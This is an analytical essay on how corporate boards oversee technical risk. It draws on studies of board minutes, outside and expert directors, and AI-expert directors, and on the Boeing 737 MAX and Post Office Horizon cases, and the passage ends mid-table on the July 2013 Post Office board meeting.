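Many important matters never reached a vote. About a quarter of the items concerned the business itself, and in two thirds of those the board only received an update. One company lost a major strategic partner and had to find another. The chief executive kept the directors informed about his negotiations, chose the new partner himself, and explained his choice to them. Two meetings later he asked them to approve the legal papers, which was the only decision they made about the partnership.

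Directors asked for more information on 26% of audit items but only 14% of items about particular business projects. One board spent two meetings discussing which employees should get a company car, and of what type, and then wrote a new policy. Directors may press hardest on subjects they understand, but these boards also had specific duties concerning audits and personnel, which would produce the same pattern.

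### What a rare refusal can mean

A board that refuses only 2.5% of proposals may still constrain its chief executive, because he can anticipate what the directors would reject. Suppose the chief executives of two companies each want a budget of 130. The first knows that his directors will accept no more than 100, so he asks for 100 and they approve it unanimously. The second asks for 130 and gets it, because his directors would have approved any figure. Neither board refused a proposal, but the first board's limit reduced the budget by almost a quarter.

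Votes with the chief executive can also hide directors' objections. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that thought the proposed annual budget was far too large. One demanded a new budget with large cuts, and the study coded its vote as disagreement with the chief executive. At the other company, the chief executive said he regarded the directors' interference as close to a vote of no confidence. The directors gave in and approved his original budget, so the study coded them as agreeing with him. The minutes record plenty of argument before votes, and directors who lost the argument often voted with the majority anyway.

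Votes are therefore a poor measure of a board's influence. In 63% of meetings, the directors asked for more information, took an initiative, or voted against what the chief executive wanted. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call such boards "active monitors", which is fair as a description of effort, but directors can ask for information without being able to judge it. At two large companies in the sample, the boards considered costly early-retirement plans and asked how much they would cost. One chief executive gave a total without explaining what it included, and his board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave a detailed breakdown, but his board still postponed its decision until the next meeting because it wanted to know who would qualify and which professions the company would hire from.

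Researchers could compare management's early drafts, including proposals it later dropped, with the papers directors finally received, to see whether a board that nearly always agrees is shaping proposals or just accepting them. They could also study what happened after a demanding director left for an unrelated reason, such as illness. Proposals should become bolder after she leaves if management had been trimming them to satisfy her, but should stay the same if the board had been accepting whatever it received.

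Neither comparison would show whether the board understood the technical part of what it approved. Directors may force management to trim every budget without ever questioning the engineering. A test of their understanding would need independent specialists to read a sample of old board papers, without knowing how the projects turned out, and mark the faults that a competent reader should have caught. One could then check whether the directors had asked about those faults. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach did not run such a test, and they did not record how technical an item was or whether the decision turned out well.

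The sample has other limits. Ministers appointed the directors, reappointment did not depend on how the directors or the company performed, and most directors received only $185 to $350 per meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect that directors with more money at stake would be more active. The minutes also omit private conversations between the chief executive and the directors. At one company, the operating figures became so bad that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so. He found another job and the company publicly thanked him, so anyone working from public records would have counted his departure as voluntary.

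In the minutes, boards whose attending directors had more executive experience requested information and disagreed with the chief executive more often. Boards with a larger share of outside directors did both less often. These are only associations from eleven companies, but they suggest that independence without relevant experience may not produce much questioning.

### When outside directors help

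Directors' effect on a company is hard to measure because companies choose their directors. A firm in trouble may add outsiders to its board, and a simple comparison would then make the outsiders look responsible for the trouble. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, avoided this problem by studying a change in US rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and the stock exchanges then required independent majorities on whole boards. Some companies already complied, while others had to add outsiders whether or not they wanted them, so their later results give some evidence of what outsiders do.

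*When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, a 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues covering 2,897 firms from 1996 to 2005, found that performance improved when outsiders joined the boards of firms that were easy for an outsider to learn about, and got worse when they joined the boards of firms that were hard to learn about. Duchin and colleagues treated a firm as hard to learn about if few stock-market analysts followed it, if the analysts' earnings forecasts were far off, or if the analysts disagreed with one another.

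The differences reported in the draft are large, though the published article's figures may not be the same. A share of outside directors one standard deviation higher (roughly a firm's typical distance from the average) went with a return on assets 2.2 percentage points lower in firms that were hard to learn about and 1.6 points higher in those that were easy to learn about. Averaged over all firms, outsiders made no difference, which may explain why so many earlier researchers found no reliable effect of board independence.

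This is a reason for boards of technical organisations not to treat independence as sufficient. Outsiders who know little can do more damage than insiders who are slightly self-interested, much as Dessein's model predicts. But the measure Duchin and colleagues used captures information asymmetry much more than expertise asymmetry. They would class an aircraft maker as easy to learn about if analysts forecast its quarterly earnings accurately, even if none of those analysts could tell whether its aircraft were safe. They also judged success by profits and share prices over a few years, which would rarely reflect a fault that causes one disaster every twenty years.

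### Experts and their loyalties

If the trouble with outside directors is that they know too little, a board might appoint outsiders who know the subject. The best evidence on this comes from finance, because large American companies have long had bankers on their boards.

Güner, Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Financial expertise of directors*, found that bankers on boards influence companies' decisions, but often to the benefit of banks. Their 2007 manuscript of the same title covers 282 large American non-financial companies between 1988 and 2001. In the baseline estimate, a typical company invested 36 cents more for every extra dollar of cash it earned. With a commercial banker on the board, that figure fell by 12 cents because the company could borrow more and depended less on its own cash.

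The loans went mostly to companies that already had good credit and rather poor investment opportunities. Companies that had trouble raising money got no such help. The effect came from directors whose own banks were lending to the company. Investment bankers, who earn fees from takeovers and bond issues, showed a similar pattern. Companies with an investment banker on the board issued more bonds and made worse acquisitions, losing about 1% more of their value in the five days around a takeover bid than other companies did.

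Companies may invite bankers onto their boards because they already plan to borrow. Güner and colleagues tested this using the American banking crisis of the late 1970s and early 1980s, when bankers were less attractive as directors. Boards that filled many seats in those years had fewer bankers long afterwards, for reasons that should have little to do with their companies' investment plans in the 1990s. The estimate based on the crisis was in the same direction but less precise. There was no equivalent test for investment bankers, so companies prone to bad takeovers may be more inclined to choose them as directors.

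Financial experts who did not work for a bank had no measurable effect on the policies studied, but accountants made up only 0.5% of the directors in the sample, too few to show much. Güner and colleagues mention two studies in which accounting knowledge seemed to help. Agrawal and Chadha found that companies had to correct their published accounts less often if somebody on the audit committee had an accounting or similar qualification. DeFond, Hann and Hu found that share prices rose when a director with accounting knowledge joined the audit committee, but not when another kind of financial expert did. Share prices only reflect what investors hope for, so the finding on corrected accounts is better evidence. These directors may have helped when others did not because an audit committee has to check accounts, and accountants know how to do that.

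Expert directors may also understand a risk and still want the company to take it. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied American banks around the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, by both balance-sheet and market measures. They did slightly better than other banks before the crisis and much worse during it. In a 2010 draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking and Performance?*, Minton and colleagues found that the link between financial expertise and poor results during the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

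Minton and colleagues looked into whether powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans, and concluded that this did not explain their results. They think the experts supported the additional risk, and that it may well have been in the shareholders' interest at the time. Banks that already meant to take more risk may also have looked for directors who understood it, and evidence from a single crisis is not enough to settle the question.

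In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, expertise makes a director more likely to be informed but does not change what she wants. The bank directors could probably read a risk report better than a retired senator, but knowing more about finance would not have made a director who served shareholders give more weight to the losses of creditors, taxpayers and customers. A board that appoints an expert to prevent harm to the public therefore has to consider whose interests she will serve.

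### The dispute over AI experts

Companies have begun to appoint directors for their knowledge of AI. Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood tracked 1,120 large and medium-sized companies in developed countries for *Enhancing AI Governance*, a paper from the MSCI Institute, which is part of a stock-index firm. The share of companies with at least one AI expert on the board rose from about 15% at the end of 2021 to 25% in June 2025. Only 286 of the 14,528 directors, or 2%, counted as AI experts, and most of them served on only one company's board, so an expert director usually has no colleague who can check her judgment.

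Tufford and colleagues then asked how many of these experts were in a position to use what they knew. They counted an expert as "integrated" if he or she was independent of management, sat on fewer than four boards, held a committee seat or another real role on the board, and had a financial stake in the company's success. Only 14% of boards had such a person. Experts most often failed to qualify because they lacked such a role, which suggests that some boards recruited experts and then left them out of the committees where directors do much of their work.

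These figures describe who sits on boards and do not show that boards with integrated experts oversee AI any better. Tufford and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hasija and colleagues, who found less misconduct at firms whose lead independent director combined expertise with independence, time and motivation, but that study was not about AI. The test for a financial stake is also somewhat questionable. A director passes it if she owns at least $150,000 of the company's shares or if the company's rules require directors to own some. Owning shares may well make her work harder for investors, but it also gives her a reason to want a product released if the release will make the shares jump.

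Counts of expert directors depend heavily on who qualifies as an expert. Business Chief (2026), a trade magazine, cites the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart's finding that 46% of new directors at S&P 500 companies have technology experience, nearly three times the share in 2021. It also cites the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that only 2.7% of S&P 500 directors have disclosed expertise in AI. The magazine points out that a retired telecoms chief counts as having technology experience. Even "AI expertise" may cover people who have introduced AI in call centres but have never designed a safety test.

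In *Board Oversight of AI*, three partners at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (Gesser, Juergens and Regner) argue against looking for directors with deep AI expertise. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* dates the memo to April 15, 2026. The partners say few people both know AI deeply and are qualified to be directors of a public company. Corporate Board Member's *Boards May Need To ‘Build’ Their Own AI-Literate Candidates* describes the same shortage, drawing on a 2026 report by the recruiters Heidrick & Struggles. Gesser and colleagues add that many of the available candidates have investments in AI companies or business ties to suppliers. They also worry that the other directors would defer to the expert, stop challenging management, and lose their reason to learn about AI themselves. They do not oppose appointing a good candidate if a board can find one.

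Other directors admit that they know too little. *Boards Need to Step Up on AI*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Robert Maciejko and three co-authors, cites a 2025 EY finding that two thirds of directors think their boards don't know enough about AI, and a 2026 Conference Board finding that only 23% call themselves fluent in it. According to the post, the National Association of Corporate Directors found in 2025 that 27% of boards had written AI governance into a committee's charter, and a 2026 survey by the consultancy Protiviti and BoardProspects, a network for directors, found that 26% of boards discussed AI at every meeting.

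Directors have no obvious motive to exaggerate their ignorance, so the surveys are believable evidence that many feel out of their depth. The surveys are much less useful for measuring how much directors don't know, because people who know little about a subject are badly placed to judge what they are missing. BriefGlance's *The AI Dividend* (2026) reports that the survey by Protiviti and BoardProspects also links frequent discussion of AI with higher returns on AI investment. A company whose AI projects are going well has more reason to talk about them, so the link does not show that discussion produced the returns.

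Maciejko and his co-authors describe boards that failed to act because they felt unable to challenge management, and others that approved AI projects with little scrutiny because nobody wanted to slow things down. They recommend that boards ask a standard set of questions every quarter, such as who is accountable for each high-risk system and when the company would stop using it, and divide the work among existing committees. Like the Debevoise lawyers, they do not insist on an expert director, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Such questions can expose a missing control or owner, but they help less when management gives a confident technical answer that is wrong.

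The worry about deference is reasonable, but its importance depends on what the other directors could have contributed. Suppose ten lay directors each have an independent 5% chance of spotting a fault in a proposal. Together they have a 40% chance. If an expert with a 50% chance replaces one of them and the other nine keep trying, the board's chance rises to 68%. If the nine stop reading and leave everything to her, it is 50%. Deference then removes much of the benefit of having her, but the board is still more likely to spot the fault than it was without her.

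If the fault is so technical that each lay director has only a 1% chance of seeing it, ten of them have about a 10% chance between them. With the expert, the chance is 54% if the others keep trying and 50% if they give up, so deference lowers the board's chance only slightly in the cases where it most needs an expert. Deference is dangerous when the appointed expert lacks the relevant skill or has a reason to keep quiet. If her chance of raising the fault in the first example is only 5% and everybody defers to her, the board's chance falls from 40% to 5%. A board should therefore worry more about choosing the wrong expert, or one with the wrong interests, than about deferring to a good one.

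Gesser and colleagues also say that very few companies depend on AI so heavily that they need an expert director. A company that develops advanced AI is one of the few. Their objections about scarcity and conflicts of interest also apply most strongly to such a company, since many of the people who could judge its tests work for, or own shares in, the company or its competitors.

For other companies, Gesser and colleagues recommend relying on management and outside advisers. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law says that a director is "fully protected" when she relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, or from experts the company has selected with reasonable care, on matters she reasonably believes to be within their competence. This protection is sensible because directors can't check everything themselves, but it covers reliance on the staff the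 board oversees. A director can therefore approve a dangerous proposal on their word and be legally safe, so the fear of being sued gives a board little reason to look for someone who could tell it that the staff are wrong.

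## Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's main business court, has ruled twice on whether Boeing's directors did enough to oversee aircraft safety. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let shareholders proceed against directors who, according to the complaint, had no regular way of hearing about safety. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) dismissed a suit against a board that had discussed safety at every meeting.

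### One sensor

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as an update of an airliner that had been flying since the 1960s. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so the nose tended to rise too far in certain manoeuvres. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor on the side of the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do it again after the pilots had pulled the nose back up.

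The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts the two crashes that followed. In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after six minutes, killing all 157. Both times, a false reading from one sensor had set off MCAS.

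A director with no engineering training could have asked what would happen if the sensor failed. Boeing's engineers could have answered that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. But *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, states that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A director who did not know about that test would have had little reason to doubt the four-second figure.

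### What reached the directors

The most detailed account of what the board knew comes from the 2021 opinion. Shareholders had brought a derivative suit, meaning they sued on the company's behalf and any money recovered would go to the company. The board normally decides whether to bring such a claim, so the shareholders first had to show that most directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability and could not judge the claim impartially. A judge decides this before anyone testifies and takes the complaint's specific allegations as true. The shareholders had obtained board papers before they sued, so their account had some documentary support, but they chose what to quote. The directors said in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the judge had ruled on a partial record and that the full one would support them. The parties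 settled before any court decided who was right.

According to the account that the Court of Chancery accepted for the purpose of its ruling, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. Safety was not a regular item on the full board's agenda, and management had no standing duty to report on it. Managers raised it when they chose to, and what they reported was either favourable or about business matters such as production rates and the certification timetable.

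The Lion Air aircraft crashed on October 29, 2018. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive and chairman, wrote to the directors about a week later. In mid-November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had withheld information about MCAS. Muilenburg assured the board that the MAX was safe, and management pointed to the airline's maintenance and crew in explaining the crash. The directors held their first call about the crash on November 23, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 the board decided to delay any investigation of its own until the regulators had finished theirs, or until the board thought one appropriate. The second aircraft crashed in March 2019.

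This was mainly an information asymmetry. At least two directors had aviation experience. David Calhoun, the lead director, had run General Electric's aircraft-engine business, and Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines. Either could presumably have followed an explanation of a control system that depended on one sensor. After the *Journal*'s article, Boeing's directors, like Weber's constitutional king, had a source of information besides their own managers, but they took the article to the managers accused in it and accepted their reply.

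After the second crash, Calhoun told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first one and had helped assess the risk. The shareholders alleged in their complaint that this was false. Zurn treated the alleged falsehoods as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing, which mattered because the law required the shareholders to show more than negligence.

### What a director can be liable for

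Delaware law protects directors in several ways. Section 141(e) protects them when they rely in good faith on officers and chosen experts. A charter clause, common in large companies, also frees them from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness. Shareholders therefore generally have to prove bad faith to recover money for a failure of oversight.

The leading case is *Caremark*, a 1996 Chancery decision about a health-care company. Under the test that grew out of it, directors act in bad faith if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting problems to them, or if they consciously fail to monitor the system they have. Open Casebook's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)* explains why the test is lenient. Delaware's usual deference to directors' business judgment covers only what directors do. When they have done nothing, the test itself provides the deference by treating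 inaction as a breach only if it amounts to disloyalty.

Few claims survived this test until the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill, et al* (2019), a case about Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a deadly outbreak of listeria. Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations and decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. According to a commentary published by JD Supra, the court ruled that directors must make an effort to be informed about a compliance issue that is "mission critical", and that a system that leaves such reports to managers' discretion does not satisfy this duty.

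Aircraft safety is as central to Boeing's business as food safety is to Blue Bell's, and Zurn applied *Marchand* almost point by point. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both forms of bad faith: that the board had no system for hearing about safety before the Lion Air crash, and that it ignored the crash as a warning afterwards. She allowed the claim against the directors to proceed but dismissed the one against Boeing's officers. *Boeing*, a law firm's memorandum (Weinstein, Epstein and Lucas, 2021), places the ruling in a series of recent cases in which the court refused to dismiss such claims early.

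Section 141(e) gave the directors little protection on the first point, because it covers reports that directors have received, and the complaint was about reports that nobody was required to give them. Its application to the weeks after the crash is less clear. The section lets directors rely in good faith on statements like Muilenburg's, since he was an officer talking about his company's main product. But good faith is hard to claim when a national newspaper has just reported that the company withheld information about the system in question.

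*Marchand* puts pressure on a board to close an information gap, and in particular to stop managers from deciding what the board hears, but much less pressure on it to acquire the skill to judge the reports it receives.

### The same gap at the regulator

Boeing employees did much of the checking of the aircraft that the company's board could have assumed FAA engineers were doing. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer, whose employees act as the agency's "authorized representatives". They examine designs and test results on the FAA's behalf while working for managers who want the aircraft approved. The arrangement exists because the manufacturer's engineers know the design and the agency could not hire enough people to match their expertise. The FAA, as principal, had therefore delegated part of its monitoring to its agent, Boeing.

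The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which this failed. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed describing MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. Representatives who knew of the test pilot's ten-second reaction did not report it to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

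The FAA also lost track of the software as it changed. MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the surface by up to 2.5 degrees. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but the officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not. When Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked those officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, they agreed, thinking it was still the original version.

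The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and their judgement that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient" is partly political. But the details are based on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents, and prosecutors also pursued some of the same events. In January 2021, as Zurn recounts, Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million to resolve a charge related to the FAA's evaluation of the MAX.

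Unlike a company director, the FAA had its own specialists, but this did not always help. The House report describes disputes, including one over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables, in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. Despite this estimate, it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, accepting a risk that it believed would be short-lived.

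### Managers and engineers

Weber's expert deals directly with his master and gets much of his advantage from his training. At Boeing, many of the people who understood the aircraft best never spoke to the board. In 2015, three years before the first crash, one of the authorized representatives raised the right question by asking whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, urged the head of the programme to stop production because exhausted staff were making mistakes. His warning concerned the quality of the work, not the design of MCAS, and according to the complaint, management did not pass it on to the directors.

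AirInsight (2020), a trade publication, summarises the House committee's conclusion that Boeing inadequately addressed or dismissed concerns its own employees had raised about MCAS. In Weber's terms, the managers who did this had an advantage over the board in official information, because they received the reports from below and decided which went further up. That gave them real authority even over matters they understood less well than their subordinates did. A board that thinks of "the technical staff" as a single body will miss this, because some of the staff may be as frustrated with management's account as the directors ought to be.

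The House report blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers as well as management's lack of transparency, so the failure wasn't simply a case of greedy managers silencing honest engineers. Muilenburg had trained as an aerospace engineer himself. If the directors had picked one of the MAX's designers at random in 2017 and asked about the sensor, the designer might well have sincerely reassured them that pilots would respond within four seconds. Direct access to the engineers would mainly have shown the directors that the specialists disagreed, without showing which of them was right.

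### The new safety committee and the door plug

After the second crash, the board formed an Aerospace Safety Committee. In November 2021 the parties to the shareholders' suit signed a settlement that brought Boeing $237.5 million and included further reforms built around that committee. As Zurn describes them, Boeing separated the posts of chief executive and chair, set up a safety organisation that reports to both the committee and the chief engineer, and undertook to have at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. The last promise goes beyond what *Caremark* requires, but each of these directors needs only one of the three kinds of knowledge, so someone who had overseen the safety of medicines might qualify.

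In practice, the committee consisted of independent directors with extensive experience in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety. It met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, roughly every six weeks. Management had to tell the committee or the board about significant safety incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The cause was much simpler than the problems with MCAS. A supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To reach them, workers at Boeing's factory had to remove the four bolts that held the plug. They closed the plug without putting the bolts back, recording the removal or having the work inspected for quality.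 Nobody working on the plug that day had experience with door plugs.

| | First crash, October 2018 | Door plug, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee |
| Safety on the board's agenda | No regular item | Every meeting |
| First discussion among directors | Optional call after 25 days | Committee meeting within a day |
| Directors' own inquiry | Postponed in February 2019 | Visit to the factory after 13 days |

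The right-hand column shows a clear improvement in how quickly the board learns of an accident and acts on it. The committee met twice more within a week to consider whether the fault pointed to wider problems in production. The evidence on prevention is much less favourable. In March 2024 the FAA completed a special audit that identified 97 alleged cases of noncompliance. The Department of Justice concluded that Boeing had breached its 2021 agreement, though the federal judge who rejected the resulting plea deal said it was unclear what exactly Boeing had done. In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board traced the blowout to production mishaps that it called symptomatic of "systemic nonconformance issues".

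None of this proves that the reforms were useless. Boeing had laid off and rehired a large part of its workforce during the pandemic, and the outcome might have been worse without a board safety committee. One accident can't show whether the reforms helped, because there is no way to know what would have happened without them. Reports that managers write for a committee also depend on what managers notice. In December 2023 the committee heard that employees were using Speak Up, the company's system for raising concerns, less than the year before. That could mean that the factory had fewer problems or that people had given up reporting them, and even an expert director could not tell which from the count alone.

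### A channel and what comes through it

Shareholders sued again after the blowout. They argued that the directors had seen dozens of red flags, a term courts use for warnings so clear that ignoring them implies bad faith, and listed reports to the board over 95 pages of their complaint. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. She called the reporting a best practice and objected to treating its volume and depth as evidence of disloyalty. Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as a new and inexperienced workforce, rather than breaches of the law. Others covered problems, such as debris left inside aircraft, that the shareholders did not connect with the missing bolts. In her view, the directors had seen at most yellow flags, several of which came with management's account of what it was doing about them.

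The two rulings largely support the suspicion that directors get more legal protection from having a reporting channel than from understanding what is reported. The reports on "stamping", in which workers certify that they have completed a step, are a good example. In 2023 management wrote that stamping violations had been "steady" since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. It also listed new training, root-cause analysis and better data displays. Zurn read this as a problem that management was working on and that did not require board action. An experienced production engineer might have read three flat years as evidence that the training was not working and asked what else management had tried, but the law did not require any director to read the reports that way.

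The law also gives directors little reason to gain technical expertise. Liability requires a conscious failure, so a director who takes the word "steady" for good news has not consciously disregarded anything. A colleague who recognises the danger and does nothing is more exposed to liability. Expertise can therefore worsen a director's legal position in principle, but the effect is probably small in practice, because judges presume good faith and a director who tries to fix the problem is safe even if she fails.

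But a board can't rely on the channel alone. If the reports had shown an obvious and serious violation of the law and the directors had knowingly let it continue, the 23 committee meetings would not have protected them. The second half of the 2021 ruling also concerned a warning that directors already had. Still, the courts have good reasons for restraint. If every yellow flag in a board paper could support a lawsuit, directors would ask for fewer papers. A judge who had to decide whether directors truly understood a production report would also be a layperson reviewing specialists, with help from expert witnesses hired by each side. Zurn was ruling on whether the shareholders had alleged bad faith, and a board can oversee its factories badly in good faith.

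The board's approval of production targets shows how much it still depended on management's word. In April 2022 management forecast that Boeing would make 38 MAX aircraft a month by the end of the year. By December it had rated staffing, quality, suppliers and the health of the factory as yellow or red risks and moved the target to mid-2023. In April 2023 it told the board that the planned rate was "proceeding with manageable risk". Zurn took the delays as evidence that the targets responded to risk, and they do suggest that. But to judge whether the remaining risk was manageable, the directors were relying on an assessment from the people responsible for meeting the target.

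The most telling item in the 95 pages required no engineering knowledge to understand. The door plug left the factory without its bolts after a removal that nobody had recorded. According to Boeing's later plea agreement, the FAA had taken numerous formal or informal actions since 2019 over the company's policy on removals. Management's compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned that the FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action. Zurn found that the complaint did not show that the directors knew what those notices were about, so the notices did not count as a red flag. Any director could have asked for a one-page list of the letters' subjects.

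## The Post Office board and the Horizon software

Unlike Boeing's directors, who never asked what the regulator's letters were about, the Post Office's directors asked whether they could trust Horizon, the accounting software in the UK post offices that the company runs. Managers repeatedly told them that it was robust, but it sometimes showed losses that had never happened. Courts had been convicting people based on its figures since 2000.

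### Losses that never happened

Sub-postmasters run most post offices as small businesses, under contract to the Post Office. In about September 1999, the company began installing Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu, in their branches. Horizon recorded counter transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office treated the shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt.

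If a customer withdrew £200 and the connection failed halfway through, the clerk might hand over the money without Horizon recording the withdrawal. The branch would then appear to be £200 short, although nobody had taken or mislaid anything. Other faults could produce much larger gaps, and a sub-postmaster who saw only the final figure could not trace them.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report (2025) estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence. Prosecutors charged at least another 50 to 60 people who were not convicted. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* gives more than 700 convictions but counts only branch managers. The Post Office brought the prosecutions itself in England and Wales. It also made thousands of people repay money that had never gone missing, and about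 10,000 people are now eligible for compensation. The families of thirteen people say their relatives took their own lives because of Horizon, and the inquiry's chair, the former judge Sir Wyn Williams, does not rule that out.

### What the specialists knew

Some Fujitsu employees discovered before the first branch went live that Horizon could show false losses and gains. Williams is also satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this while the first version was in use, until 2010. He is satisfied too that employees at both companies knew about faults in the version that replaced it. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Williams has not yet published the evidence for these findings.

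The best account so far of what reached the board is *Reflections on a Selection of Evidence Before the Inquiry* (Dawson and Steward, 2024), written by two governance experts whom the inquiry instructed. It examines three episodes. In the earliest, from 2004, the Post Office was in a civil dispute with a Mrs Wolstenholme, who had counter-claimed for £180,000. The two sides jointly instructed an expert, Jason Coyne, who found that Horizon was defective.

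The chief executive received an email headed with a warning that the company risked damage to its reputation and future losses if it lost a case about the reliability of Horizon's data. The executives did not brief the board. Some people who could have read Coyne's report did not, and others read it but did not pass it on. Royal Mail owned the Post Office at the time and ran the prosecutions through its central legal department, and it was unclear which company was responsible for them.

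This was a simple information asymmetry. A director who knew nothing about software could have understood the importance of a report in which the expert chosen by both sides had found the system defective.

### How managers answered the board

By 2010, complaints had made the board uncomfortable about calling Horizon robust. David Smith, the managing director, asked Rod Ismay, the head of product and branch accounting, to write a paper on whether it was. Ismay concluded that Horizon was robust but, like any system, depended on what users typed in.

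Ismay later told the inquiry that his paper summarised existing conclusions and was not a fresh investigation. He had drawn on discussions inside the company, including with its IT staff. He said the belief at the time was that no independent expert evidence pointed to a serious problem with Horizon. Coyne had supplied such evidence six years earlier, but apparently nobody Ismay spoke to mentioned it. The board had asked for a check, but the paper only described what staff already believed. Any director could have found this out by asking what Ismay had tested.

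In January 2012 Les Owen, an outside director, wanted assurance that sub-postmasters' claims in the magazine *Private Eye* had no substance. Susan Crichton, the head of legal and compliance, replied that Royal Mail's internal auditors had examined the system, that the accountancy firm Deloitte had reviewed their reports, and that the result was very positive. She added that the Post Office had won every criminal prosecution in which it had relied on Horizon's integrity.

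The first half of this answer left out the findings of the company's external auditors, EY. In their opinion for the year to March 2012, as in the year before, they judged the controls over who could access and change the IT systems to be ineffective. Weak controls of this kind matter in a criminal case because someone other than the sub-postmaster may have altered the record.

A competent audit can also miss errors that matter to a defendant. External auditors check whether the company's accounts as a whole are materially correct. A £20,000 error in one branch is far too small to affect that, but it is large enough to get somebody convicted of theft. A director who hears that the auditors are satisfied may not realise that their assurance covers only the accounts as a whole.

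The second half of Crichton's answer, the claim of a perfect record, was weaker still. It was not necessarily false when she made it, because some of the 50 to 60 defendants who escaped conviction may have had their cases after 2012 or outside England and Wales. But many of those who were convicted had pleaded guilty. As the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry explains, a defendant charged with both theft and false accounting could hope to stay out of prison by admitting false accounting, and nobody tests the software when a defendant pleads guilty. Horizon's figures had also helped to secure the convictions, so the convictions were hardly independent proof that the figures were right.

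Horizon could also be "robust" overall and still lead to many false accusations. Suppose that in one year, 50 of 10,000 branches have a shortfall because somebody stole, and Horizon shows a false shortfall in another 50. Its results are correct for 99.5% of branches, so a manager could honestly call it robust, but a prosecutor who relies on the shortfall alone will accuse an innocent person half the time. The managers who defended Horizon kept saying that the overwhelming majority of transactions had no problems, which was compatible with hundreds of false accusations. For directors who did not see this, the expertise asymmetry was more about evidence and probability than about computers.

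### Second Sight and the board meeting of July 2013

In 2012, under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to review sub-postmasters' cases. The reviewers were supposed to be independent, but the Post Office paid and managed them. Alice Perkins, who chaired the board, pushed for the review to include old criminal cases and felt her managers were resisting.

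The outside directors heard very little about the work until a conference call on July 1, 2013. They had expected to discuss the company's strategic plan and had no briefing paper. One of them, the civil servant Susannah Storey, explains in her *Second Witness Statement* that she was the first director to represent the government's shareholding. On the call, the chief executive, Paula Vennells, told the directors what to expect from the interim report, which they received a week later.

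| Subject | What directors heard on July 1 | What the report said on July 8 |
|---|---|---|
| System-wide faults | No systemic issues | No evidence of any found so far |
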